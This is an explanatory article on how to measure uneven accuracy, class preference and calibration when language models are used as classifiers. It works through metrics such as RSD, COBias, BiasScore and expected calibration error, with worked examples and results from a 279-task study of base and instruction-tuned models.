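# Uneven confidence across answer classes in instruction-tuned and larger language models

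## How a language model chooses a class and what its confidence means

When a language model is used as a classifier, its confidence can be uneven across classes, meaning that it is reliable for some answers but not for others. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "complaint" and "not a complaint", "harmful" and "benign", or four news topics. A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge text collections to predict what text comes next, and it can also classify inputs if given a suitable prompt. People usually check such a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of inputs it sorts correctly. That average can rise while the model still confidently puts inputs in one class when they belong in another. Anyone who relies on the confidence, for instance by passing only the doubtful cases to a human, will then trust those wrong answers.

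### From a question to a class

A shop might use a language model to pick out the complaints among its incoming messages. The shop's software gives the model a prompt, which is text containing one message ("The parcel came on Tuesday, two days after you said it would"), the question "Is this a complaint?" and an instruction to answer yes or no.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the next position in the text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a list of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. Suppose "yes" gets 0.42 and "no" gets 0.18. The other 0.40 lies on tokens the shop has no use for, such as "The" or "It". The software drops those and divides each allowed answer by the total of the allowed answers:

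0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70 for "yes", and 0.18 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.30 for "no".

The model chooses the class with the higher probability, so the message goes into the complaints tray. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for the answers "True" and "False". Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, apply the same choice rule to any fixed set of answers. The rule ignores the margin, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 put the message in the same tray as 0.99 and 0.01.

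*OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, applies no further correction to "yes" and "no" because each is a single token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Every extra factor is below one, so a long label can lose to a short one just because it has more tokens. Suppose a model that sorts news gives the one-token label "Sports" a probability of 0.20. If it gives 0.10 to the first token of "Business & Finance" and 0.90 to each of the other two, that label gets 0.081 and the model chooses "Sports".

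The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The cube root of 0.081 is about 0.43, so "Business & Finance" now scores highest by a wide margin, but largely because its second and third tokens are predictable given the first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found both errors when they tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a Yahoo topic dataset. The model chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often with raw products and overused labels like "Business & Finance" with normalisation.

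Rescaling the scores to sum to one does not correct for label length, because it divides every label's score by the same number. An apparent preference for a class can therefore come from the scoring rule alone. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) wrongly presents this rescaling as making labels of different lengths comparable. Reif and Schwartz do normalise for length wherever a task's labels differ in token count.

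### Base models, tuning, size and demonstrations

A base model has learned only to predict text, so when given an instruction, it may continue it with similar text instead of answering. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on instructions paired with good answers. Barolo points out that the training objective is still next-token prediction; the new examples shift the probabilities towards answering. Preference training adds a signal about which of several answers is preferred by a person, or by a model used in place of a person.

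A released model labeled "instruct" may have had preference training as well as instruction tuning. Mistral's "Ministral 3 Instruct" models, for example, had instruction tuning first and then preference training, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). A comparison between a base model and its "instruct" version can therefore measure the combined effect of both.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them. Larger models usually do more tasks and do them better, but training can matter more than size. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a test in which people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, to answers from GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

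Demonstrations are example messages with their correct answers, placed in the prompt before the message that the model has to classify. They change only the prompt, not the model's parameters. They often help, but they can also bias the model towards one answer. Dikaios and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The three classes were equally common. Without demonstrations, about 26% of the model's answers would have had to move to another class for its answer shares to match the true shares. With a single "neutral" demonstration, this rose to 61%, which is possible only if one class takes about 94% of all answers.

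### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Here are ten invented messages to the shop, three of which are complaints.

| Message | Truth | Probability of "yes" | Answer | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 | right |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 | right |
| 3 | no | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 | wrong |
| 4 | no | 0.1 | no | 0.9 | right |
| 5 | no | 0.1 | no | 0.9 | right |
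| 6 | yes | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 | right |
| 7 | no | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 | wrong |
| 8 | no | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 | wrong |
| 9 | no | 0.4 | no | 0.6 | right |
| 10 | no | 0.4 | no | 0.6 | right |

The model classifies seven of the ten items correctly. Class accuracy, also known as recall, is the share of items truly in a class that the model puts in that class. It is 3 of 3 for "yes" and 4 of 7 for "no". Precision is the share of items the model puts in a class that truly belong there, which is 3 of 6 for "yes" and 4 of 4 for "no". The model therefore finds every complaint, but half of the items it labels as complaints are not complaints.

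Confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer it chooses, so with two classes it never falls below 0.5. It is easy to define here because the list of answers is fixed. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that in free text, many different strings can express the same answer, so the answer has no single probability.

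A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, as when it predicts 0.9 but the true rate is 0.8 (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*).

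The standard summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between accuracy and average confidence across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Each gap is an absolute difference, weighted by the group's share of the predictions. In the table, five predictions have confidence 0.9 and four of them are right, so the gap is 0.10. Another five have confidence 0.6 and three of them are right, so the gap is zero.

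ECE = (5/10) × 0.10 + (5/10) × 0 = 0.05

The model looks well calibrated across all ten predictions, but not within each answer. The six "yes" answers have an average confidence of 0.75 and are right half the time. The four "no" answers also average 0.75 and are all right. The model is therefore overconfident by 0.25 when it answers "yes" and underconfident by 0.25 when it answers "no". The ECE barely reflects either error because each confidence group mixes the two answers and the errors mostly cancel.

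ECE also depends on how many groups one chooses, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) warns. It ignores the sign of each gap and so doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, which is why *ConfidenceBench* also reports a signed average gap (+0.05 for the table). A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a rule that answers "no" with confidence 0.7 to all ten messages is right seven times and has an ECE of zero, but it never finds a complaint. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a constant classifier can be perfectly calibrated.

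Average accuracy also hides differences between classes. A model that correctly classifies 90 of 100 complaints and 50 of 100 other messages has an average accuracy of 70%. A model that gets 70% of each class right has the same average, but the first model does no better than random guessing on the other messages.

Suppose also that this model has confidence 0.70 in every answer, so that its ECE is zero. It answered "yes" 140 times and was right 90 times, or 64%. It answered "no" 60 times and was right 50 times, or 83%. The model is overconfident in its "yes" answers even though complaints are the class with the higher accuracy, so a model is not always overconfident about the class it handles worst.

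### Token probability and stated confidence

All the confidence figures above come from token probabilities, which someone chatting with an assistant normally doesn't see. The alternative is stated confidence, a probability such as "0.8" that the model writes in its reply when prompted for one. The two can differ widely for the same answer.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions and measured each answer's token probability after different preceding texts. The probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change of context reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. The answers were mostly short free text, so probabilities rescaled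 over a fixed yes/no set would probably vary less with context. Even so, a claim that a model "is overconfident" is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

The calibration gap between stated confidence and token probability also varies by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability on multiple-choice questions in African languages, while the two errors were about equal in English.

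Token probabilities are often unavailable or limited. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them from Gemini starting with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI cut the number of tokens it reports them for from 20 in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.2 and 5.4. With only five tokens reported, an unlikely class can be missing from the list.

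When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of its final "yes" depends on that reasoning (*Not All Flips Are Conformity*, 2026). A high probability may therefore reflect little more than a "yes" that fits the preceding text.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed developers' public reports on nine recent model releases and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. Evidence about class probabilities therefore comes mainly from open models. For many closed models, researchers must use stated confidence or counts of answers instead.

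### Three questions to keep apart

A model's accuracy can differ by class, it can favour a class regardless of the input, and its confidence in a class can be unjustified. A model can have some of these problems without the others, although people often treat them all as a single question of "bias".

Accuracy can differ by class in a model that favours none. Take 100 articles each on sport, business and technology. The model gets all the sport right, and it swaps half of the business articles with half of the technology articles. Class accuracies are 100%, 50% and 50%, and yet the model has used each label exactly 100 times. (With two equally common classes this cannot happen: higher accuracy on complaints than on other messages means that the model answers "yes" more than half the time.)

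A model can also strongly favour one class and still have information that distinguishes the classes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, borrows a distinction from psychology between sensitivity, the ability to tell two classes apart, and the criterion, the tendency to give one answer rather than the other. In Laubrock's pilot work, four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a human or an AI, and none recognised more than 16% of the AI messages. Yet the confidence ratings of one, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked the AI message as more likely to be AI in 69% to 90% of AI-human pairs, depending on the prompt. Its failure came mostly from a bias towards answering "human". The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, tended to rank human messages as more likely to be AI, which a bias towards one answer cannot explain.

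A model can favour a class and still have justified confidence in it. A rule that answers "no" to every message with confidence 0.7 favours that class as strongly as possible, but its confidence is exactly right if "no" is the correct answer for 70% of the messages.

Reif and Schwartz found that, across 279 tasks, larger and instruction-tuned models were more accurate and treated classes more evenly, but their average probabilities were often further from an even split. They inferred that these models make more confident predictions on some classes but not on others, so a subtler bias remains even when accuracy improves.

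## Measuring unequal accuracy and preference for a class

Reif and Schwartz base their finding on two measures. RSD measures how much accuracy varies across classes. BiasScore measures how far a model's average probabilities are from even, regardless of accuracy. RSD and BiasScore can move in opposite directions for the same model. Both have several alternatives, some with nearly the same name but a different formula.

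### Accuracy that differs by class

A confusion matrix shows, for each true class, how many items the model put in each class. *COBias and Debias* (Lin and You, 2024) includes one for Llama-2-13B, an open Meta model, which sorted 5,000 articles from the news dataset AGNews into four topics. This 2024 result is weak evidence about current models, but it illustrates the measures well.

| True topic | Called World | Called Sports | Called Business | Called Tech | Total | Class accuracy |
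|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,093 | 64 | 126 | 3 | 1,286 | 0.85 |
| Sports | 9 | 1,247 | 14 | 0 | 1,270 | 0.98 |
| Business | 25 | 4 | 1,167 | 8 | 1,204 | 0.97 |
| Tech | 156 | 27 | 822 | 235 | 1,240 | 0.19 |
| All | 1,283 | 1,342 | 2,129 | 246 | 5,000 | 0.75 overall |

The model labeled 822 of the 1,240 Tech articles as Business. Its accuracy was 19% on Tech and 97% on Business, a gap that the overall accuracy of 75% doesn't show. The Tech accuracy in this matrix is well below the 48% average over three prompts, each with a different demonstration.

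The simplest summary is the standard deviation of recalls (RStd). With aᵢ for the accuracy on class i, ā for the mean of the class accuracies and K for the number of classes:

RStd = √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / K )

For the matrix this is 0.33. RSD, the relative standard deviation, measures the deviations from the overall accuracy a instead, and then divides by it:

RSD = √( Σ (aᵢ − a)² / K ) / a

This gives 0.33 / 0.75 = 0.44. Reif and Schwartz divide by accuracy to compare easy tasks with hard ones. A model with class accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 and one with 0.3 and 0.1 both have an RStd of 0.10, but their RSDs are 0.125 and 0.50. Dividing by accuracy also makes RSD fall whenever overall accuracy rises, even if the gap between the classes stays the same.

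COBias, short for Contextual Oddity Bias, is the average absolute difference in accuracy over all pairs of classes:

COBias = Σ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (number of pairs)

Four topics make six pairs. The three pairs that include Tech differ by 0.66, 0.79 and 0.78, and the other three by 0.13, 0.12 and 0.01. The average is 0.42. Like RStd, COBias is an absolute measure. *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification* (2026) proposes a relative counterpart, the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality.

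Lin and You also define a single-class version. For each class it finds the "odd" class, meaning the wrong answer that the model gives most often for items of that class, and compares only those two accuracies:

COBias (single) = Σ |accuracy on the odd class of i − aᵢ| / K

Business is the odd class for World, Sports and Tech, and World is the odd class for Business. The four differences are 0.12, 0.01, 0.78 and 0.12, which average 0.26. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of each difference, so World and Business each add 0.12 even though the model called 126 World articles Business and only 25 Business articles World. Lin and You concede that accuracy differences sometimes fail to show which class's items the model is assigning to which other class. The share of a class that the model assigns to its odd class, 822 / 1,240 or 66% for Tech, shows this more directly, but they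 found it a less effective target for correcting a model.

All of these averages can hide one class with low accuracy among many with high accuracy. Lin, Wang and You (2025), in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, mention a 14-class task on which Llama-2-13B reached 88% accuracy overall but 28% on the class "Nature". If the classes were equally common and the other thirteen all had the same accuracy, each of those thirteen would be at about 93%. COBias would then be only 0.09, because accuracy would differ only in the 13 of 91 class pairs that include "Nature". Anyone who cares about the worst-served class should look at its accuracy directly.

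### When a gap in accuracy shows a preference

Low accuracy on Tech may mean that the model favours Business regardless of the article, or that Tech articles are harder to classify because many are about companies. RSD and COBias cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to separate a model's preference for a class from the difficulty of that class, because the classes are only letters. If the correct answers sit at random positions, questions with the answer A are no harder on average than questions with the answer D, so a large gap in recall must come from the letter or its position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced RStd to measure such gaps. In the same paper, LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, scored 53.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the options in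 their original order. It scored 68.2% when every correct answer was moved to A and 41.2% when every one was moved to D.

The argument depends on random placement, as *Look at the Text* (2024) stresses. It adds a second measure, the entropy of a model's answers over repeated shuffles of the options, which shows how much the answers vary when only the order changes.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, do not leave the placement to chance. They ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option text stands at every letter exactly once. If the model sticks to one option text throughout, that question adds one answer to each letter. Only questions on which the model changes its choice can make the letter counts uneven, and so the standard deviation of the letter shares is exactly a product:

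SD of letter shares = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares, calculated only on those questions. A model that flips on 60% of questions with a skew of 0.05 scores 0.03, and so does one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.30. Ok and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had nearly the same score from opposite combinations of flip rate and skew. RStd can be split in a similar way under the same rotations. So even when a gap certainly reflects a preference, a single number cannot distinguish a strong preference that affects few questions from a mild one that affects many.

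This design does not work for classes with a meaning of their own, such as the topics of news articles, because they cannot be rotated. For those classes, researchers have to measure how often the model gives each answer.

### Counting the answers

Label-share distance compares how often the model outputs each class with how often each class is correct:

Label-share distance = ½ × Σ |share of answers in class i − share of items truly in class i|

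The distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to move to another class for the two sets of shares to match, and it runs from 0 towards 1. In the AGNews matrix, the model gave 925 too many Business answers and 72 too many Sports answers, so 997 of 5,000 would have to move, and the distance is 0.20. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses this measure under its statistical name, total variation distance. The measure needs no probabilities, so it can be used with closed models.

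With two equally common classes, label-share distance is exactly half the gap between the two class accuracies. It then equals RStd and half of COBias, so it adds no information to either. If a paper leaves out the class accuracies, readers can calculate them from the overall accuracy and the distance. Bhatt and Ivanova report an accuracy of 59% and a distance of 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B on a balanced set of yes/no reading questions, so the class accuracies must have been about 100% and 18%.

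With three or more classes, the measures can diverge because errors can cancel in the label shares. In the earlier example, where the model swaps the labels of half of the business and technology articles, label-share distance is zero but COBias is 0.33.

The label-share distance also changes little when a model mislabels a rare class. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compares labels from language models with human labels on 500 Bengali social media posts. Humans assigned 20 posts to "Technology", and the models assigned 8.25 on average. This shortfall adds only about 0.01 to the distance, although the models used the label less than half as often as the humans did. *MultiSoc-4D* therefore reports a ratio for each class, the model's count divided by the human count, which is 0.41 for "Technology". In the AGNews matrix, the same ratio is 1.77 for Business and 0.20 for Tech. Unlike the earlier measures,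 the ratio shows which classes the model overuses and underuses.

Choi, Xu and Xue (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, measure the same mismatch with a different formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports both this divergence and RStd, which is sensible because the divergence concerns the answers given and RStd concerns the accuracy for each letter.

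A preference can also depend on the input, and a measure totalled over all inputs may then miss it. *RELIC* (2025) asks models whether a string of symbols fits a grammar given in the prompt. Most of the models tended to reject short strings, while GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini accepted more strings as length increased, and nearly all of them at length 50. A model that leaned towards "no" on short inputs and equally towards "yes" on long ones could have a label-share distance of zero.

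### Averaging the probabilities

BiasScore uses the model's probabilities in place of its answers. Reif and Schwartz set aside 32 items per task for it. They average the probabilities over the items of each true class separately, and then average those class averages with equal weight. With p̄ᵢ for the resulting average probability of class i:

BiasScore = ½ × Σ |p̄ᵢ − 1/K|

Averaging within each true class first corrects for an uneven sample. Suppose 24 of the 32 messages are not complaints. A model that is certain and correct on every message would have a plain average of 0.25 for "yes" and would seem biased towards "no". Its class averages for "yes" are 1 and 0, which have a mean of 0.5, so BiasScore is correctly zero.

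The correction fails if a class is missing from the 32 items. Reif and Schwartz then leave that class out of the averaging. If they still compare the result with an even split over all labels, a perfect model on a three-class task with one class missing gets average probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a BiasScore of 0.33. The largest possible BiasScore also depends on the number of classes. It is 0.5 for two classes and 0.75 for four.

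*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) uses the names "Bias Score" and "RStd" for different measures. It credits its Bias Score to Reif and Schwartz but computes it from answer counts and omits the factor of one half, so the score can reach 1.5 with four options. Its RStd is the standard deviation of the answer shares divided by 1/K, and does not use recalls. Neither value is comparable with those in the papers it cites.

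### A model that improves while its BiasScore rises

Suppose the shop tests its complaint classifier on 100 complaints and 100 other messages, before and after further training. All the figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complaints ("yes") | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy on other messages ("no") | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Mean probability of "yes" on complaints | 0.55 | 0.97 |
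| Mean probability of "yes" on other messages | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| RSD | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| COBias | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Label-share distance | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| BiasScore | 0.035 | 0.16 |

Before training, the class accuracies are 0.35 above and below the overall accuracy, so RSD is 0.35 / 0.55 = 0.64. The model answers "yes" to 90 complaints and 80 other messages. That is 0.85 of all messages, 0.35 more than the correct share of 0.5. Its mean probability of "yes" is (0.55 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.535, only 0.035 above 0.5.

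Training improves every measure based on answers, yet BiasScore more than quadruples because, unlike the other measures, it depends on margins. Before training, the model nearly always prefers "yes", but only slightly. A probability of 0.53 counts as a full "yes" in the label shares but adds almost nothing to BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz warn that a model with an average probability split of 55% to 45% can still give the same answer every time.

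After training, the margins are wide. The simplest explanation for the averages in the table is that nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Averaging such probabilities is nearly the same as counting answers, which is why BiasScore and label-share distance are now both 0.16.

The change from the untrained to the trained model can be split into two steps. The first is sharpening, which raises confidence without changing any answers. Pushing each of the untrained model's probabilities to 0 or 1 raises BiasScore from 0.035 to 0.35, while accuracy, RSD, COBias and label-share distance stay the same. In the second step the answers improve, and BiasScore falls to 0.16. The trained model leans less towards "yes" than the untrained one, but with much more confidence.

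A higher BiasScore with a lower RSD is not enough to establish Reif and Schwartz's inference that larger and tuned models are more confident on some classes but not on others, though they may be right. In the example, the model is nearly certain of both its "yes" and its "no" answers.

Sharpening can also lower BiasScore. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on every complaint and 0.45 on every other message. All its answers are right, so RSD, COBias and label-share distance are zero, but BiasScore is 0.22. Reif and Schwartz call such a bias hidden and expect it could cause errors on harder items. That seems reasonable, since a slightly misleading message could raise 0.45 above 0.5, while 0.99 would have to fall much further to change the answer. If the probabilities moved to 0 and 1 without changing any answer, BiasScore would drop to zero.

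The right measure depends on what the shop wants to know. If missing a complaint would be serious, the shop should look at accuracy on complaints, which was already 0.90 before training. The staff who read the complaints tray will care more about how many of the 100 other messages end up in it, which was 80 before training and 35 after. RSD and COBias show that the classifier is more accurate on one kind of message than the other, but not which kind. Label-share distance matters to a manager who reports the number of complaints, because the model would have counted 170 before training and 132 after, when there were actually 100. Comparing BiasScore with label-share distance gives a hint about margins. If BiasScore is much smaller, most of the unwanted "yes" answers have narrow margins, and a slightly higher cutoff may change many of them. A slightly higher cutoff would be much less likely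 to do so after training.

These numbers don't measure whether the confidence is justified. A model that is certain of every answer and wrong on half of each class has a BiasScore of zero. Detecting this overconfidence requires a different measure, such as class-wise calibration error.

### Assumptions about class balance

The example has the same number of messages of each kind, which keeps the measures simple. Real data are seldom this balanced, and imbalance affects the measures in different ways.

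RSD gives every class equal weight in its sum but measures each class's deviation from overall accuracy, which the largest class dominates. This choice makes a large difference in Lin and You's results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct) on a test of drug interactions. About 83% of the items were "Negative", and the model got 17% of them right, compared with 30% to 73% on the four rarer classes. Overall accuracy was 0.22, but the mean of the class accuracies was 0.43. Reif and Schwartz's formula gives an RSD of 1.33. Measuring from the mean of the class accuracies and dividing by that mean, as Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) do in *SATA-BENCH*, gives 0.47 for the same confusion matrix.

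Xu and colleagues report both RSD and RStd on questions with several correct answers, and the two measures can rank models very differently. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest RSD of all the models, 0.03, but a high RStd of 17.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B had an RSD of 0.45 but an RStd of only 6.9 points.

COBias and RStd do not depend on how common each class is, provided that each class has enough items. With few items, chance alone produces gaps between class accuracies. If a model is truly 70% accurate on every class and the test has 25 items per class, COBias will still average around 0.10.

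Label-share distance works for any mix of classes if the true shares are known. On the drug test it is 0.67 for ChatGPT. Someone who didn't have the true labels and compared the answers with an even split would get only 0.23. Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this problem by using balanced test sets, where the true split is even. But the distance also depends on the mix, even for the same model. The shop's trained classifier has a distance of 0.16 on balanced messages. On a stream with 92% complaints, it would miss as many complaints as it wrongly labeled other messages as complaints, and the distance would be zero.

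Balanced accuracy, the mean of the class accuracies, is a better guide for estimating how common a class is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing classifiers used to compare how often models misbehave, because ordinary accuracy, precision and the F1 score all depend on the class mix. It is equivalent to Youden's J, which for two classes is the sum of the class accuracies minus one. In the shop's case, J is 0.10 before training and 0.62 after. If the true share of complaints rose by 20 percentage points, the share of "yes" answers would rise by only 2 points before training and by about 12 after it. The class accuracies can still be unequal when J is high, since accuracies of 0.97 and 0.65 give the same J as 0.81 and 0.81.

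BiasScore does not depend on the class mix of its sample, but it still treats an even split as the ideal. The rule that always answers "no" with confidence 0.7 has a BiasScore of 0.20, even where "no" is correct exactly 70% of the time.

The small sample is a further problem, and it affects confident models most. An unbiased model that is certain of every answer and 80% accurate on each of two classes will have an average BiasScore of about 0.06 on a test with 16 items per class, because its errors in the two classes rarely cancel. A hesitant model whose probabilities all stay near one half would score almost zero. Some of the difference in BiasScore between hesitant and confident models may therefore be noise. Averaging over many tasks does not remove this noise, because the score takes an absolute value and so chance imbalances towards either class raise it.

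For all these reasons, a good value on one measure is weak evidence of a good value on another. Reif and Schwartz tried five sets of demonstrations per task. For the base version of Llama-2 7B, picking the set with the lowest BiasScore cut the average BiasScore from 0.077 to 0.024 but raised RSD from 0.69 to 0.76. For the chat version, it cut BiasScore from 0.141 to 0.070 and RSD from 0.42 to 0.25. The shop's classifier suggests a reason. Average probabilities closely match the answers the model will give when margins are wide, but are a poor guide to them when margins are thin.

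## What 279 tasks showed about size and instruction tuning

In one large experiment, Reif and Schwartz computed RSD and BiasScore for ten models on 279 tasks. They found that accuracy can become more even across classes while average probabilities become less even. This pattern was clear for instruction tuning but weak for size, and the experiment does not establish whether the models' confidence is unjustified for some classes.

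### The experiment

The tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. Reif and Schwartz took the English tasks whose answer is one of a fixed list, such as "yes/no" or "A/B/C", and that had at least 300 test items. The largest groups are sentiment analysis (39 tasks), text categorisation (30) and detection of toxic language (25). In 197 of the tasks there are only two classes. (An appendix table lists just 39 two-class tasks, but its counts add up to 139 instead of 279, so it is probably a copying error.)

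Each task had up to 1,000 items for measuring accuracy and RSD, 32 separate items for BiasScore, and a pool of 64 more for demonstrations. The models, all from 2023, were Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Reif and Schwartz published their results in June 2024.

They ran the models with 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations and averaged the results over three random draws. To save computing time, they ran Falcon 40B with only 0, 8 and 16 demonstrations and two draws. They also capped the prompt at 1,024 tokens and dropped any demonstrations that did not fit, so tasks with long inputs sometimes got fewer than 16. This may be one reason going from 8 to 16 changed little.

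### More even accuracy, less even probabilities

With two demonstrations or none, every model had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models were around 0.9. On a task with two equally common classes and an overall accuracy of 50%, an RSD of 0.9 means class accuracies of 95% and 5%, so the model gives nearly the same answer every time. With eight demonstrations, RSD fell to around 0.4. BiasScore ranged from 0.25 without demonstrations to about 0.05 for the best model in its best setting.

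The figure of 0.4 fits the tuned models better than the base models. Reif and Schwartz give exact averages for six models with eight demonstrations, this time over five draws. They measure performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B base | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.141 |
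| Llama-2 13B base | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B base | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.085 |

In all three pairs the tuned version has a lower RSD and a higher BiasScore. The effect is largest for Llama-2 7B, where RSD falls by 40% and BiasScore rises by 83%. It is much smaller for Mistral, where RSD falls by 10% and BiasScore rises by a third.

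The evidence on size is weaker. From Llama-2 7B to 13B, BiasScore rises slightly in the base version (0.077 to 0.088) but falls slightly in the chat version (0.141 to 0.134). Reif and Schwartz state that smaller models have lower BiasScores, but at this setting that is true only of the base models. Differences between model families are larger than the effect of size. Mistral 7B base does better than Llama-2 13B base on all three measures with about half the parameters. Its RSD is close to that of Llama-2 7B chat, but its BiasScore is less than half as high, so a model can have fairly even accuracy without having uneven probabilities.

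RSD falls partly because its formula divides by accuracy, which rises. Multiplying RSD by F1, as a stand-in for accuracy, gives a rough estimate of the absolute spread between classes. For Llama-2 7B, instruction tuning cuts that spread from about 0.32 to 0.24. Going from 7B to 13B cuts it only from about 0.32 to 0.29 in the base version and leaves it at about 0.24 in the chat version. These estimates are inexact because they multiply averages over many tasks, but they suggest that the larger models were more accurate without narrowing the gaps between classes very much.

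### How demonstrations and labels changed the result

The choice of demonstrations mattered at least as much as tuning. Llama-2 7B base has an average RSD of 0.38 with the set that gives the best F1 on each task, and 1.08 with the set that gives the worst. The 0.38 is below the chat version's average of 0.42, but one can identify the best sets only after seeing the results.

Reif and Schwartz found that performance had a correlation of −0.74 with RSD and −0.30 with BiasScore. Squaring these shows that performance shares 55% of its variation with RSD and 9% with BiasScore. Some of the stronger correlation is again due to RSD being divided by accuracy.

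BiasScore varied with performance in four of the six models. In those four, it was about twice as high for the worst demonstrations as for the best, for example 0.197 against 0.095 in Llama-2 7B chat. In the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, it was almost the same for the best and the worst (0.068 and 0.071 for Llama-2). A high BiasScore is therefore a useful sign of poor accuracy in the tuned models, but not in these two base models.

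For the 197 two-class tasks, Reif and Schwartz also varied how many of the eight demonstrations in the prompt belonged to the more common class, from four to all eight. Neither bias measure got notably worse until seven or eight demonstrations had the same label. Reif and Schwartz concluded that the models, especially the instruction-tuned ones, are robust to this imbalance.

The averages do not support so strong a conclusion. At each level of imbalance, one set of demonstrations favoured one class and another set favoured the other, and the results average the two. Suppose a model's average probability for "yes" is 0.60 with balanced demonstrations, so its BiasScore is 0.10. If mostly "yes" demonstrations raise the probability by 0.08 and mostly "no" demonstrations lower it by 0.08, the BiasScores are 0.18 and 0.02, which still average 0.10. With two classes, this average stays flat until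 the shift exceeds the model's own preference, then rises. The published curves have the same shape, so moderate imbalance may have changed many answers without affecting the curves.

The result agrees with what Dikaios and colleagues saw with the most unbalanced kind of prompt, one with a single demonstration. A single "neutral" demonstration made a model put nearly all its answers in one class.

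A model may have learned from its training text to expect some labels more than others because of their meanings, as with "yes" or "toxic". To see whether this explains the bias, Reif and Schwartz looked separately at 18 tasks whose labels are interchangeable, such as the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions. Bias was usually lower on these tasks, most clearly with few or no demonstrations. But RSD stayed fairly high, and tuned models with eight or more demonstrations were often more biased on these tasks than on the full set, so the labels' meanings don't fully explain the bias. With only 18 tasks, though, a few unusual ones could change the average substantially.

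### Does the divergence show uneven confidence?

Reif and Schwartz infer from higher performance and lower RSD that accuracy improved on most classes. This is likely but does not necessarily follow. If a model's class accuracies go from 0.9, 0.9 and 0 to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, its average accuracy rises and its RSD falls from 0.71 to 0.20, but it gets worse on two of the three classes.

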